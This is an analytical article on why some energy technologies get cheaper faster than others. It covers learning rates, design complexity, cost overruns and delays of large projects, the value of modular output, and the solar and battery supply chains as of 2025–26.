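The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, so it doesn't depend on how long a doubling takes. Suppose two technologies both have a learning rate of 15 percent, but one doubles its cumulative production every two years and the other every ten. After a decade, the cost of the first has fallen by 56 percent and the cost of the second by 15 percent. If production of small units doubles more quickly, they could therefore get cheaper much faster than large plants, even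 if size and learning rate turned out not to be correlated.

### Design complexity and customisation

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, sort technologies by how complex their design is and how much each unit has to be adapted to its site or user, not by size. Complexity depends on both the number of parts and how strongly they affect one another. In an interview with Roberts, in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggests asking whether an engineer who changes one part must also change others. For example, a phone can take a larger battery if the voltage stays the same, but a wind turbine may fall apart if it is given longer blades and nothing else is changed.

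Each of the two scales has three levels, and together they give three types of technology.

| Type | Design and customisation | Examples | Expected learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardised | Solar modules, LED lamps | Fastest |
| 2 | Moderately complex, partly customised, or both | Wind turbines, cars, rooftop solar systems | Intermediate |
| 3 | Highly complex, highly customised, or both | Nuclear plants, building retrofits, biomass plants with carbon capture | Slowest |

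Complexity slows learning because engineers can't fully simulate or test the product in a laboratory. They have to build it, run it, and use what they learn to improve the next one. Customisation slows learning because much of what people learn in one place becomes useless in another (IIT Delhi, *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation*, 2020). A solar panel is the same in India and Switzerland, whereas the design of a biomass plant depends on what it burns.

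This account explains some cases that unit size alone can't, such as the falling cost of large, standardised reactors in South Korea. France also had some success with a continuous, centralised national programme. Another such case is that the same rooftop solar panel costs more to install in some countries than in others.

Larger units are usually more complex, so the effects of size and complexity on learning are hard to separate. In Wilson and colleagues' data, the R² between unit cost and number of parts is 0.77, more than twice the R² between size and learning. Unit size could therefore predict learning rates fairly well even if only complexity affected them.

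Complexity and customisation seem to be a better explanation than unit size, but there is little evidence that they also predict better. Malhotra and Schmidt's paper compares 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi, while Sweerts and colleagues' sample has 41. Where each technology sits in the paper's table depends on judgement, and somebody who knows that reactors have become expensive may be quicker to call them complex. Malhotra and Schmidt accept that researchers still need a systematic and replicable way to measure both characteristics, whereas anyone can look up unit size.

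Schmidt told Roberts that his newer research, then unpublished, suggested that fast learning also requires a fairly complex manufacturing process. A stone axe is simple and standard, but it takes about five steps to make and leaves little to improve, whereas a solar module takes hundreds of steps. This added condition is plausible and would explain why some simple goods never get much cheaper, but a theory that adds a condition to fit known cases needs testing on new ones. Schmidt thinks the scheme can distinguish a learning rate of 10 or 12 percent from one of 20 or 25 percent, but not 12 from 15.

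*Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) applies the idea to forecasting the cost of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It divides each machine into components and gives each component the learning rate of mature technologies with similar complexity and customisation. The researchers first checked this method against past costs. They project that removal with a liquid-solvent design will cost $341 a tonne once the industry can remove a billion tonnes a year, with a 90 percent range of $226 to $544. The range for a design based on calcium oxide is $230 to $835.

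These ranges are wide, but they reflect the uncertainty better than the practice Schmidt criticises, in which modellers give direct air capture the learning rate of solar panels. There is still no direct test of whether unit size or the two-part scheme better predicts learning rates for the same set of technologies before those rates are known.

### Learning divides among parts and places

Even when a learning rate is reliable, it may be unclear which parts of a plant it applies to. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) examine this question in *The structure of technological learning* for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The core of an electrolyser is the stack, a modular product that factories can make in large numbers. Most of the plant's cost comes from everything else, including compressors, tanks, engineering, permits and construction.

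Stacks come in two main variants, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM), which use different materials and suppliers. If learning is fully shared between them, PEM stacks start from about 24 gigawatts of experience, nearly all of it from alkaline units. If learning is separate, PEM stacks start from about 1 gigawatt. With a learning rate of 20 percent in both cases, cutting the cost of PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about $60 billion of spending on stacks under shared learning and about $3 billion under separate learning.

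Progress is twenty times as expensive when knowledge is shared because the first doublings of cumulative production are cheap, and a technology that counts only its own history has more of them ahead. This doesn't mean that isolation helps. If Chinese and Western makers of both variants all learned separately, each group would have to pay for its own doublings. Atouife and Jenkins conclude that reaching a given cost in every region would then take substantially more production and investment in total. They also assumed the learning rates, so their figures show how sensitive forecasts are, not how fast electrolyser costs actually fall with production.

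The rest of the plant matters at least as much. Atouife and Jenkins assume a 10 percent learning rate for it, because site work and permits tend to improve more slowly than factory products. Suppose the stack makes up 40 percent of a plant's cost, and both parts go through ten doublings. The stack's cost then falls to 11 percent of its original level, but the whole plant's cost falls only to 25 percent. The stack is now just 17 percent of the plant's cost, so further progress in the factory has little effect on the total.

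Learning can slow in a similar way within the stack itself. Ouassou and colleagues describe a study of PEM cells in which the bipolar plates, whose cost falls quickly as production grows, drop from 51 to 24 percent of the total cost after a thousandfold increase in production. As parts whose costs fall more slowly make up more of the total, the learning rate of the whole cell declines.

Experience with site work may also stay in the country where people gained it. For the plant costs outside the stack, Atouife and Jenkins estimate that the United States would need to build about 54 gigawatts and spend $64 billion to reach $1,000 per kilowatt if it could learn only from its own projects. If learning were global, the world would have to build about 189 gigawatts, but projects everywhere would help lower costs for American buyers.

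How far costs fall therefore depends heavily on how much of the finished plant is made in a factory. Some suppliers already sell stacks and supporting equipment together as a standard package. This could let more of the plant's cost fall as worldwide production grows, although permits and construction would remain largely local.

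## Cost overruns, delay and the value of finishing in stages

Besides learning rates, a buyer has to consider that a project may cost far more than planned and open years late. Reactors and large dams have a bad record on cost and schedule, while solar farms and power lines have a good one. Unit size probably explains part of this difference, but the headline figures aren't enough to tell how much.

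### The record so far

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has built a database of more than 16,000 projects. The best-known average cost overruns from it appear in his 2023 book with Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done*. According to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, they are 120 percent for nuclear plants, 75 percent for hydroelectric dams, 16 percent for fossil fuel plants, 13 percent for wind farms, 8 percent for transmission lines and 1 percent for solar farms. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), a newer analysis, gives 18 percent for fossil fuel plants, 12 percent for wind farms and the same averages for the other four.

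Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University published the other main collection in 2025. It covers 662 energy projects in 83 countries and updates a 2014 study of 401. According to Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*, the projects cost $1.358 trillion against a combined budget of $812 billion, an overrun of about two-thirds. The average project overran by 40.6 percent, so the most expensive projects must have overrun by a larger percentage than the rest.

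| Project type | Projects in Flyvbjerg's sample | Average overrun, Flyvbjerg | Share over budget by more than 50%, Flyvbjerg | Average overrun, Sovacool and Ryu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% | 102.5% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% | 36.7% |
| Fossil fuel plants | 136 | 18% | 15% | 9.7% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% | −3.6% |
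| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% | −2.2% |

The two collections rank project types in nearly the same order but differ on the size of the overruns. Sovacool and Ryu's figure for dams is half of Flyvbjerg's. ENR's *Study finds big cost overruns on global dam megaprojects* describes an earlier dam study that cited a typical overrun of 207 percent for nuclear plants. The solar figures also come from few projects. Only one of Flyvbjerg's 41 solar farms went more than 50 percent over budget, but if the true rate were 10 percent, a sample of 41 would still include one or no such overruns about 7 percent of the time.

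Delays follow a similar pattern. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) reports that Sovacool and Ryu found average delays of 35 months for nuclear plants, 27 for dams and 11 for geothermal plants. Solar farms and transmission lines tend to finish early or about a month late.

### Fat tails

An average can hide a few disasters. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are common enough to dominate the average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the worst overruns with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects whose actual cost exceeds *x* times the estimate falls in proportion to

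*x*^(−*α*)

A lower *α* means a fatter tail. The estimated *α* is 2.63 for four "modular native" project types (solar, wind, transmission and pipelines) and 0.97 for the other 19 types in the database. Doubling *x* therefore cuts the share of projects beyond it to about a sixth of its previous value in the first group, but only to about half in the second.

When *α* is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean. The average of a growing sample never settles, because eventually a project overruns so badly that it pulls the average up. A reserve fund based on past averages would give little protection. No real project can cost an infinite amount, since owners run out of money or give up. An estimate of 0.97 is also very close to the cutoff of 1.

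The make-up of the two groups is a bigger problem. Software and other IT projects account for 5,360 of the 10,399 projects in the second group, and pipelines for 437 of the 612 in the first, so the comparison is largely between pipelines and IT. Without IT, the second group's average overrun falls from 54 percent to about 33 percent, against 12 percent for the first group. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also chose the four modular types from the top of a table that ranked all 23 types by overrun, so the groups were almost certain to differ. They accept that there is no reliable measure of modularity and ask other researchers to repeat the test with better data.

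The evidence of a fat tail is more direct for nuclear plants. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) finds that about a fifth of nuclear projects overran their budgets by more than 200 to 300 percent, and a fifth took more than twice as long as planned. Extreme delays were less common than extreme cost overruns.

### Which projects count, and against which budget

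Flyvbjerg's team takes its data from project owners and from written sources such as audits and academic research. It could compare costs on the same basis for 11,011 projects. The team thinks the sample makes projects look better than they are, because organisations that keep good records and share them are probably well run. Audits could have the opposite effect if auditors tend to examine projects in trouble.

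The database includes only completed projects, according to Inside Climate News, so it omits plants that their owners abandoned after spending billions. This probably makes large one-off plants look better than they are, since a half-built solar farm can still generate power.

The baseline is the estimate at the final investment decision, adjusted for inflation. Using the estimate from an early feasibility study instead would usually make the overrun look larger. Using the same milestone for every project is sensible, but builders may know much more about some projects than others at that point. A solar developer might already have a fixed price for the panels while a reactor's engineers are still working on its design. Researchers also disagree about which costs to include. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues criticise another team's history of reactor costs for how it treats different cost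 categories in *Cost overruns and financial risk in the construction of nuclear power reactors*.

An overrun measures the error in a forecast, so it doesn't show which plant is cheaper. A $5 billion plant that goes 20 percent over budget still costs less than an equivalent $8 billion plant that comes in on budget. Luck can also affect overruns. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports that delays reduced the cost of solar farms in the 2014 study, most likely because panel prices fell while developers waited.

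### Large projects and large units

That study, *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014), tested whether larger projects overrun more. Comparing technologies suggests that they do, since overruns were smaller and rarer among the technologies with smaller projects. According to Grist, the average project was 1,865 megawatts for dams, 987 for nuclear plants and 710 for fossil and biomass plants, but only 39 for solar farms and 35 for wind farms.

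However, dams were the only technology in which larger projects overran more than smaller ones. Reactors were prone to overruns at any size. Larger fossil and biomass plants, wind farms, solar farms and transmission projects had fewer overruns than smaller ones.

For solar, this makes sense if the size of the unit matters more than the size of the project. A 39-megawatt solar farm has nearly 100,000 panels, and a larger one has more of them. But unit size doesn't explain everything. *Cost Performance and Risk in the Construction of Offshore and Onshore Wind Farms* examined 51 wind farms and found no significant relationship between overruns and the size of either the farm or its turbines. Sovacool and colleagues conclude that financing, partnerships, modularity and accountability may matter more than the technology.

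The 2025 edition reports that the risk of an overrun rises sharply for projects above 1,561 megawatts. Ryu said in the university's announcement that planners may need to reconsider their approach to large-scale energy infrastructure. But few solar or wind farms are that large, so the threshold may partly reflect the difference between dams or reactors and other types of project. Project type also distorted one result in 2014, when North America had the worst record of any region but did about as well as the others once its many nuclear plants were excluded.

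### How small units limit the damage

A builder who has finished ten of a hundred identical blocks knows roughly what each one costs and can change the method or stop. Flyvbjerg told Inside Climate News that people are very bad at getting things right the first time and learn by trial and error.

Repetition also averages out bad luck. If the cost of each block is uncertain by 50 percent and the errors are independent, the total for 100 blocks is uncertain by only 5 percent. Errors that affect every block, such as a design fault or a jump in the price of copper, don't average out.

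Separate blocks also let crews work in parallel, and they confine most failures to one block. Suppose a large plant requires ten jobs in sequence, each with a 90 percent chance of finishing on time. The chance that all ten finish on time is only 35 percent, and one late job can delay the whole plant. If the plant is instead built as ten independent blocks, each with a 90 percent chance of starting on time, nine on average will do so, and a late block delays only its own output. If the blocks share a substation or grid connection, a delay there can still hold up all of them.

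Builders can use some of these methods inside a very large project. In the expansion of Madrid's metro, every station followed the same modular design, which put function ahead of architectural display. According to Saïd Business School at Oxford, the project cost less and took less time than the industry average.

A short construction period also reduces exposure to rare shocks. The school's example is a once-a-century pandemic, which has about a 3 percent chance of hitting a three-year project like Madrid's and a 10 to 15 percent chance of hitting one that takes 10 to 15 years. Five three-year projects in a row face the same total risk as one fifteen-year project, but some sections may already be carrying passengers when the shock comes.

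The school also claims that using Madrid's approach to halve the cost of every megaproject could save about £4 trillion a year worldwide. One successful metro is weak evidence for such a large saving. The school contrasts Madrid with the Channel Tunnel, whose custom design contributed to large overruns. Standard parts might have reduced the tunnel's cost, but it would still have been useless until it was finished.

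### What early output is worth

Suppose a company can build 1,000 megawatts as one plant that opens at the end of year 8, or as ten 100-megawatt blocks, finishing one at the end of each year. Eight years is realistic for a large dam, which takes 8.2 years on average, according to Power Magazine.

By the end of year 8, the large plant has produced nothing. The first block has run for seven years, the second for six, and so on, for a total of 2,800 megawatt-years at full output. The large plant then produces more than the blocks until the last two are ready, which reduces the blocks' lead to 2,500 megawatt-years. If the large plant opens three years late, the lead grows to 5,500 megawatt-years, whereas a three-year delay to one block reduces the blocks' output by only 300 megawatt-years.

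The result depends on equal capacity factors. If the blocks are solar farms at 25 percent and the plant is a reactor at 90 percent, the blocks produce 700 megawatt-years in the first eight years, and the reactor catches up in total output one year after it opens.

Early blocks can also help pay for later ones. If each block earns a fifth of its construction cost every year, total earnings by the end of year 8 are enough to pay for more than five blocks. The owner of the large plant has to finance the whole project before it earns any income.

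The table shows the most the company could pay per megawatt for the blocks and still get the same return as from the large plant. It assumes steady spending, equal capacity factors and running costs, and equipment that lasts indefinitely. The late and over-budget cases use roughly the average delay and overrun that Sovacool and Ryu found for nuclear plants.

| Large plant | Return available elsewhere | Break-even cost of blocks, as a multiple of the plant's estimated cost |
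|---|---|---|
| On time and on budget | 10% a year | 1.4 |
| Three years late | 10% a year | 1.7 |
| Three years late and 102.5% over budget | 10% a year | 3.4 |
| On time and on budget | 100% a year | 32 |

At ordinary rates of return, it is worth paying moderately more for capacity that starts producing early, and much more if the alternative is a badly run large project. In an industry that could double its capital every year, an eight-year wait would forgo so much growth that almost any working substitute would be better.

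### Short-lived equipment and uncertain prices

The example treats the value of the output as known, but in Dahlgren and Leung's investment model the price of the output varies randomly. The model compares a 25-year plant with small units that last two and a half years. The price rises by an average of 5 percent a year, with a volatility of 20 percent, and the company discounts future income at 10 percent. The company can stop production when the price falls below the running cost. It can also delay each purchase, but each new set of equipment can start operating only after the previous set has worn out.

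A company does best to buy equipment once the price of its output reaches a certain threshold. Dahlgren and Leung give the example of equipment that costs 1 per unit of capacity, takes a year to arrive, lasts five years and breaks even at an output price of 0.33. A company that can buy only once should wait until the price reaches 0.85, in case it later falls. If the company can keep replacing the equipment, the threshold drops to 0.44, because waiting would also delay every later purchase.

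A simpler calculation ignores these choices and compares only the discounted cost of replacing the equipment. If the small units last *T*ₛ years, the large plant lasts *T*ₗ and the discount rate is *r*, the two cost the same when

small-unit cost / large-plant cost = (1 − e^(−*rT*ₛ)) / (1 − e^(−*rT*ₗ))

This gives the 24 percent mentioned earlier, which rises to 50 percent in the full model. If the large plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt, the company can pay up to $500 per kilowatt for each set of small units instead of $240. At $500 each, ten sets over 25 years would cost five times as much as the plant before discounting and about twice as much after discounting.

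An earlier start alone justifies some of this extra spending. When prices are so high that the company always wants to produce, cutting the lead time from five years to 0.3 years makes its revenue worth about 26 percent more. The option to stop production matters less, and it barely affects when the company should buy short-lived equipment.

The model assumes the company is too small to affect the price of what it sells. A rapidly expanding industry could push that price down, which would reduce the value of adding more capacity. The model also treats construction costs and lead times as certain, so it leaves out overruns. Including them would usually strengthen the case for small units. Dahlgren and Leung expect small units to look better still if prices tend to return to a long-run average, because a company could install them in time to profit from a temporary spike. They also suggest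 that frequent replacement would make it easier to adopt better technology, a benefit not included in the model.

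## Solar panels, batteries and the large factories behind them

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are the clearest successes among small mass-produced technologies, so their recent growth is the best evidence of how fast such technologies can spread. Both also depend on large plants. A factory can assemble a solar panel within days, but the purified silicon inside it comes from plants that cost about a billion dollars each and take around two years to build. Growth can be very fast until the large plants run out of spare capacity, and then it slows to the pace at which new ones are built.

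### Record growth in 2025 and a slump in 2026

The world added 605 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025, 12 percent more than the year before, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported by pv magazine USA (2026). China accounted for 368 GW of it. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts the total installed by the end of the year at about 2,800 GW, the most of any generating technology. Some other counts of the 2025 additions are higher, such as the 664 GW given by Enerdata, an energy research company.

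China's National Energy Administration reported only 315 GW for the same year, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The agency counts alternating-current capacity, which is roughly what solar farms can feed into the grid. The IEA probably counts the panels' direct-current rating, which is usually higher because developers install more panels than their grid equipment can carry in full sun.

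At a capacity factor of 20 percent, 1,000 GW of solar panels produce as much energy in a year as 222 GW of reactors at 90 percent. By the same conversion, the panels added in 2025 match about 134 GW of nuclear capacity, or 112 reactors of 1,200 MW each. Builders started work on just over 12 GW of nuclear capacity that year, according to the IEA.

China added 92.92 GW of solar capacity in May 2025, its fastest month, according to official data in TaiyangNews. At 400 watts each, that is about 87 panels a second. This rate, equivalent to more than 1,100 GW a year, was temporarily high because developers were rushing to qualify for fixed electricity prices before new rules took effect in June. Many of the projects must have been under way for months. China added 45 GW in April and only 14 GW in June, according to *Chart* (Patel, 2026), an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief.

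The slump continued into 2026. China added 110.83 GW in the first nine months, 54 percent less than a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). The new rules guarantee a price for only part of the electricity, and that price is usually lower than before. An energy consultant whom Patel cites thinks developers and banks are still working out how to finance projects without the old guarantees.

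Forecasters didn't expect so large a fall. In early 2025 the research company BloombergNEF predicted 753 GW of new solar worldwide for 2026. By October 2026 it had cut this to 584 GW, below the 655 GW it counted for 2025, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). The latest forecast is 556 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). That would be a 15 percent fall from 2025, in a year when the world had far more panel factories than it needed.

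The world added almost 110 GW of battery storage in 2025, according to the IEA, about 40 percent more than in 2024 and more than the gas-fired capacity added in any year. For 2026, BloombergNEF expects 188 GW of new energy storage, able to hold 535 gigawatt-hours (GWh), with China, the United States and Australia accounting for 62 percent of it, according to pv magazine Deutschland's *BNEF prognostiziert 209 Gigawatt neue Batteriespeicher-Leistung weltweit 2027* (2026). Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) cites a total of 213 GW of grid storage in China, though this probably includes reservoirs that store energy by pumping water uphill.

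Storage is still small compared with solar. At a 20 percent capacity factor, the new panels BloombergNEF expects in 2026 would generate about 2,700 GWh a day, and the storage added that year could hold a fifth of that. Most batteries go into vehicles instead. Total battery demand passed 1,000 GWh in the first seven months of 2026, as much as in all of 2023, according to Benchmark Source.

### Falling prices and what they reveal about learning

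Long-run estimates of the learning rate for solar panels and lithium-ion batteries tend to be around 20 percent, but recent prices are a poor guide to it. Panel prices have fallen by about half since 2023 and battery pack prices by about 30 percent, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*. Global installed solar capacity grew from roughly 1,650 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,800 GW two years later, about three-quarters of a doubling. At the 22 percent learning rate that Pratama and colleagues estimated for solar projects, this growth would cut costs by only about 17 percent.

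Much of the rest of the fall in panel prices came from manufacturers selling at a loss. The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the IEA. Learning made panels cheaper to produce, but too many factories then pushed prices down further than production costs could explain. A forecaster who extended the price trend of these years would predict prices that are far too low.

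In 2026 the average lithium-ion battery pack cost $117 per kilowatt-hour, 92 percent less than in 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). The cost fell by an average of about 15 percent a year. The learning rate depends on which batteries the researcher counts, because including the phone and laptop batteries made by 2010 raises the starting total and so reduces the number of doublings. If cumulative production doubled eight times over the period, the fall in cost implies a learning rate of 27 percent, and if it doubled twelve times, 19 percent.

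Battery prices don't fall every year. The $117 is 5 percent more than in 2025, and this is only the second annual increase since BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010. Prices of packs for stationary storage fell by 45 percent in 2025, to $70, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), then rose by 23 percent after inflation in 2026, to $89. An article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), attributes the rise to unexpectedly strong demand, more expensive raw materials and a tight supply of some lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells. LFP is the cheaper of the two main battery chemistries. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027.

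Even battery manufacturers cut costs by making individual units larger. The largest storage cells now hold over 700 ampere-hours, compared with about 300 a few years ago. An executive at the Chinese company Envision told Yicai that larger cells save on land, cables, connectors and construction. The cells are still very small units, at about 2 kilowatt-hours each, but storage projects are getting cheaper partly because the cells are growing.

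### From quartz to a solar panel

A panel begins as quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. A smelter heats it with carbon in an electric furnace to remove the oxygen, which leaves silicon about 99 percent pure. A chemical plant turns this silicon into a gas, distils it and deposits it as polysilicon, which has less than one part in a million of most impurities. Another factory melts the polysilicon, pulls it into large single crystals called ingots and saws them into wafers thinner than a fifth of a millimetre. A cell factory treats the wafers so that light produces a current, and a module factory wires the cells together behind glass.

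The table gives rough figures for recent plants, and individual plants vary widely. The costs are closer to Chinese prices than to Western ones, which are often two or three times as high.

| Stage | Typical yearly output of a new plant | Rough cost | Time to build | Further time to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module assembly | 5 GW | $100–300 million | 6–12 months | 1–3 months |
| Cell | 10 GW | $0.4–1 billion | 9–18 months | 3–6 months |
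| Ingot and wafer | 20 GW | $0.8–1.5 billion | 12–18 months | 3–6 months |
| Polysilicon | 100,000 tonnes, enough for about 50 GW | $1–1.5 billion | 18–24 months | 3–12 months |
| Silicon smelter | 100,000 tonnes, enough for about 45 GW | $200–400 million | 12–24 months | 3–6 months |
| Quartz mine | 300,000 tonnes, enough for about 50 GW | $20–100 million | 2–5 years | A few months |

Plants get larger and take longer to build as you move back along the supply chain from modules to polysilicon. Smelters and quartz mines also take time, but they cost much less. Polysilicon plants cost perhaps $20–30 million per gigawatt of yearly output, compared with $40–100 million for cell factories. But polysilicon capacity is added in large steps because an efficient plant is so large, for reasons that also apply to other furnaces and chemical works.

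Polysilicon plants also need a great deal of electricity. Making a kilogram of polysilicon takes roughly 55 kilowatt-hours, so a 100,000-tonne plant draws about 600 megawatts continuously, half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The panels made from one year's polysilicon generate about 16 times as much electricity each year as the plant uses. But the first plant in a new region needs that power before any panels have been made from its polysilicon.

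The largest plants are far bigger than those in the table. pv magazine Australia (2026) reports an IEA finding that the largest plant at each stage could have met between 2 and 17 percent of world demand in 2024. Wafer manufacturing is near the top of that range. One plant in Inner Mongolia could supply all the solar demand of the European Union and India, which implies about 90 GW a year.

### From lithium to a battery

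The battery chain is slower than the solar chain at almost every stage. Lithium comes from hard rock or from salty water under deserts. A refinery purifies it into lithium carbonate or hydroxide. Another plant combines that with iron and phosphate, or with nickel and other metals, to make the powder for the cathode, the positive side of the cell. A cell factory coats metal foils with cathode and anode powders, stacks or winds them, adds a liquid, and slowly gives each cell its first charge. Pack assembly adds wiring, cooling and controls. The figures below are as rough as those for solar.

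| Stage | Typical yearly output of a new plant | Rough cost | Time to build | Further time to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack assembly | 10 GWh | $100–300 million | 6–12 months | 3–6 months |
| Cell | 30 GWh | $1.5–3 billion | 18–30 months | 1–3 years |
| LFP cathode powder | 100,000 tonnes, enough for about 40 GWh | $0.3–1 billion | 12–24 months | 6–12 months |
| Lithium refinery | 50,000 tonnes, enough for about 80 GWh | $0.3–1.5 billion | 2–3 years | 1–2 years |
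| Lithium mine | Ore or brine for 50,000 tonnes, enough for about 80 GWh | $0.5–2 billion | 4–10 years | 1–2 years |

Battery cell factories are the hardest to bring to full output, because small errors in coating or moisture can ruin a whole batch. The Swedish company Northvolt produced its first cells in late 2021 and went bankrupt in March 2025 with its main factory still far below planned output. Chinese manufacturers with experienced staff and suppliers usually reach full output much faster. A finished factory building is therefore a poor guide to how soon a newcomer can supply batteries.

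Mines take the longest to develop, and most of that time goes on exploration, permits, finance and roads before digging starts. *Energy Technology Perspectives 2023* (IEA, 2023) gives an average lead time of one to three years for clean-technology factories, but this excludes mines. A battery industry could therefore double its cell factories in two or three years and still lack lithium. Higher prices help in the meantime by encouraging existing mines to dig faster and customers to switch to other chemistries.

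### How long new factories delay growth

Suppose a government or company wants 1,000 GW of solar panels and has no factories. It orders ten, each with a yearly output of 50 GW and a construction time of two years. They produce nothing for two years and then 500 GW a year, so the thousandth gigawatt arrives four years after the decision. In general, if factories take *L* years to build and together produce *F* a year, a quantity *Q* takes

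*T* = *L* + *Q*/*F*

Twenty factories would cut the total wait to three years, and forty would cut it to two and a half. However many the buyer orders, the wait can't fall below the two years it takes to build them. Building the original ten in one year instead of two would also cut the wait to three years, without the cost of ten more factories. If the ten take two years to build and their output then climbs steadily to its maximum over the first year of operation, the buyer loses half a year's production and waits four and a half years instead of four.

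In this example, *L* covers the whole chain. If investors start every stage at once, *L* is the lead time of the slowest stage, and a module factory that opens after nine months stands idle until it can get cells. At the costs in the solar table, a complete chain from smelter to module for 50 GW a year would cost about $6–14 billion, so ten would cost $60–140 billion. The world spent almost $200 billion on factories for six clean technologies in 2024, according to the IEA, so the sum is large but not out of reach. The panels would then need sites and grid connections, which can also take years.

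A growing industry also has to build well ahead of demand. If output doubles every year and factories take two years to build, the industry will need four times its present capacity in two years, so it must always have three times its present capacity under construction. If factories take six months to build, it needs only about 40 percent of its present capacity under construction. Investors in factories that take longer to build therefore have to commit far more money before they know whether demand will keep growing, and the factories under construction will still come into operation if it doesn't.

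### The polysilicon shortage and the glut after it

Solar module factories can expand within a year, and by 2021 they needed more polysilicon than the existing plants could make. The price of polysilicon rose from under $10 a kilogram in 2020 to more than three times that by 2022. Panel prices rose by about 20 percent in a year and deliveries ran late, according to an IEA report described in PV Tech's *‘Diversification is a must’*. Yearly solar installations still increased, but the shortage slowed their growth.

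New plants ended the shortage after about two years, roughly as construction times would suggest. *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the price of polysilicon in China fell from 230,000 to 65,000 yuan a tonne in 2023 and by another 40 percent in 2024. Many companies had responded to high prices by building at the same time, often with land, tax breaks or finance from local governments, and their plants then opened together.

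Solar and battery factories have had large surplus capacity since. In 2024 the world had more than twice the solar manufacturing capacity it needed and more than three times the capacity for battery cells, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*. Enerdata reports that module factories able to make 1,315 GW a year shipped 643 GW in 2025. The oversupply affects the whole solar supply chain, and the consultancy Intertek CEA calls it "severe and persistent", as quoted in pv magazine's *Global PV additions forecast to reach 638 GW in 2026* (2026).

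In theory, idle module factories could produce 672 GW a year on top of current sales. They could supply the 1,000 GW in the earlier example in about 18 months instead of four years, without any new factories. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to install 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031. Existing factories running at full output could make that much in less than three years. Solar growth over the next few years therefore depends much more on prices, land and grid connections than on building factories.

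The usable surplus is smaller than these figures. Some idle lines are old or make panels in sizes that customers no longer want. Yicai reported that a vice-president of the solar manufacturer LONGi told an industry forum that repeated changes in panel size had wasted investment in factories. TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity* says that proposed standards could force companies to upgrade or close some module and polysilicon lines.

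Battery cell factories had more than three times the necessary capacity in 2024, but two years later some LFP cells were scarce and storage packs cost 23 percent more. Factories that existed only on paper or made the wrong kind of cell didn't prevent the shortage. The solar supply chain could have a similar problem, because nobody has tried to run all of it at its rated capacity.

The surplus may also shrink first in polysilicon, the stage where capacity would take longest to rebuild. TaiyangNews' *IEA* summarizes the IEA's forecast that between 2025 and 2030 module factories will add 230 GW of yearly capacity and wafer factories 80 GW, while polysilicon plants lose 60 GW. If demand then surged, polysilicon could again be the first stage to run short, and new plants would take about two years to build.

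### Where the plants are

China made about 80 percent of the world's solar modules in 2024 and about 90 percent of its wafers and polysilicon, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*. It made at least as large a share of the world's solar cells as of its modules, and it smelts roughly three-quarters of the world's silicon. Production is also concentrated within China. In 2022 Xinjiang had 40 percent of polysilicon capacity, and a single factory made one in seven panels, according to the IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*.

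Ordinary quartz is available in many countries, but the crucibles that hold molten silicon need a lining of exceptionally pure quartz, most of which has come from a small area around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Manufacturers use little of it, so they can keep stocks. They can also use less pure quartz, though the crucibles then wear out sooner.

China makes about four-fifths of the world's battery cells, a somewhat larger share of cathode powders and more than nine-tenths of the graphite for anodes. Its producers meet nearly all of the world's demand for LFP batteries, according to BloombergNEF. China also refines around two-thirds of the lithium. Mining is more spread out, with Australia and Chile among the largest producers, but a country that controlled only the mines would still depend on China for refining.

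Other countries can build the last stages of the supply chain fairly quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, US production rose by 40 percentage points as a share of domestic demand for solar modules and by 25 points for battery cells, helped by tariffs and tax credits. But this can shift the dependence upstream. The IEA expects the European Union's net imports of battery cells from China to fall from about half of demand in 2025 to a quarter in 2035, while its dependence on China rises from 15 to 45 percent for cathodes and stays near 75 percent for anodes.

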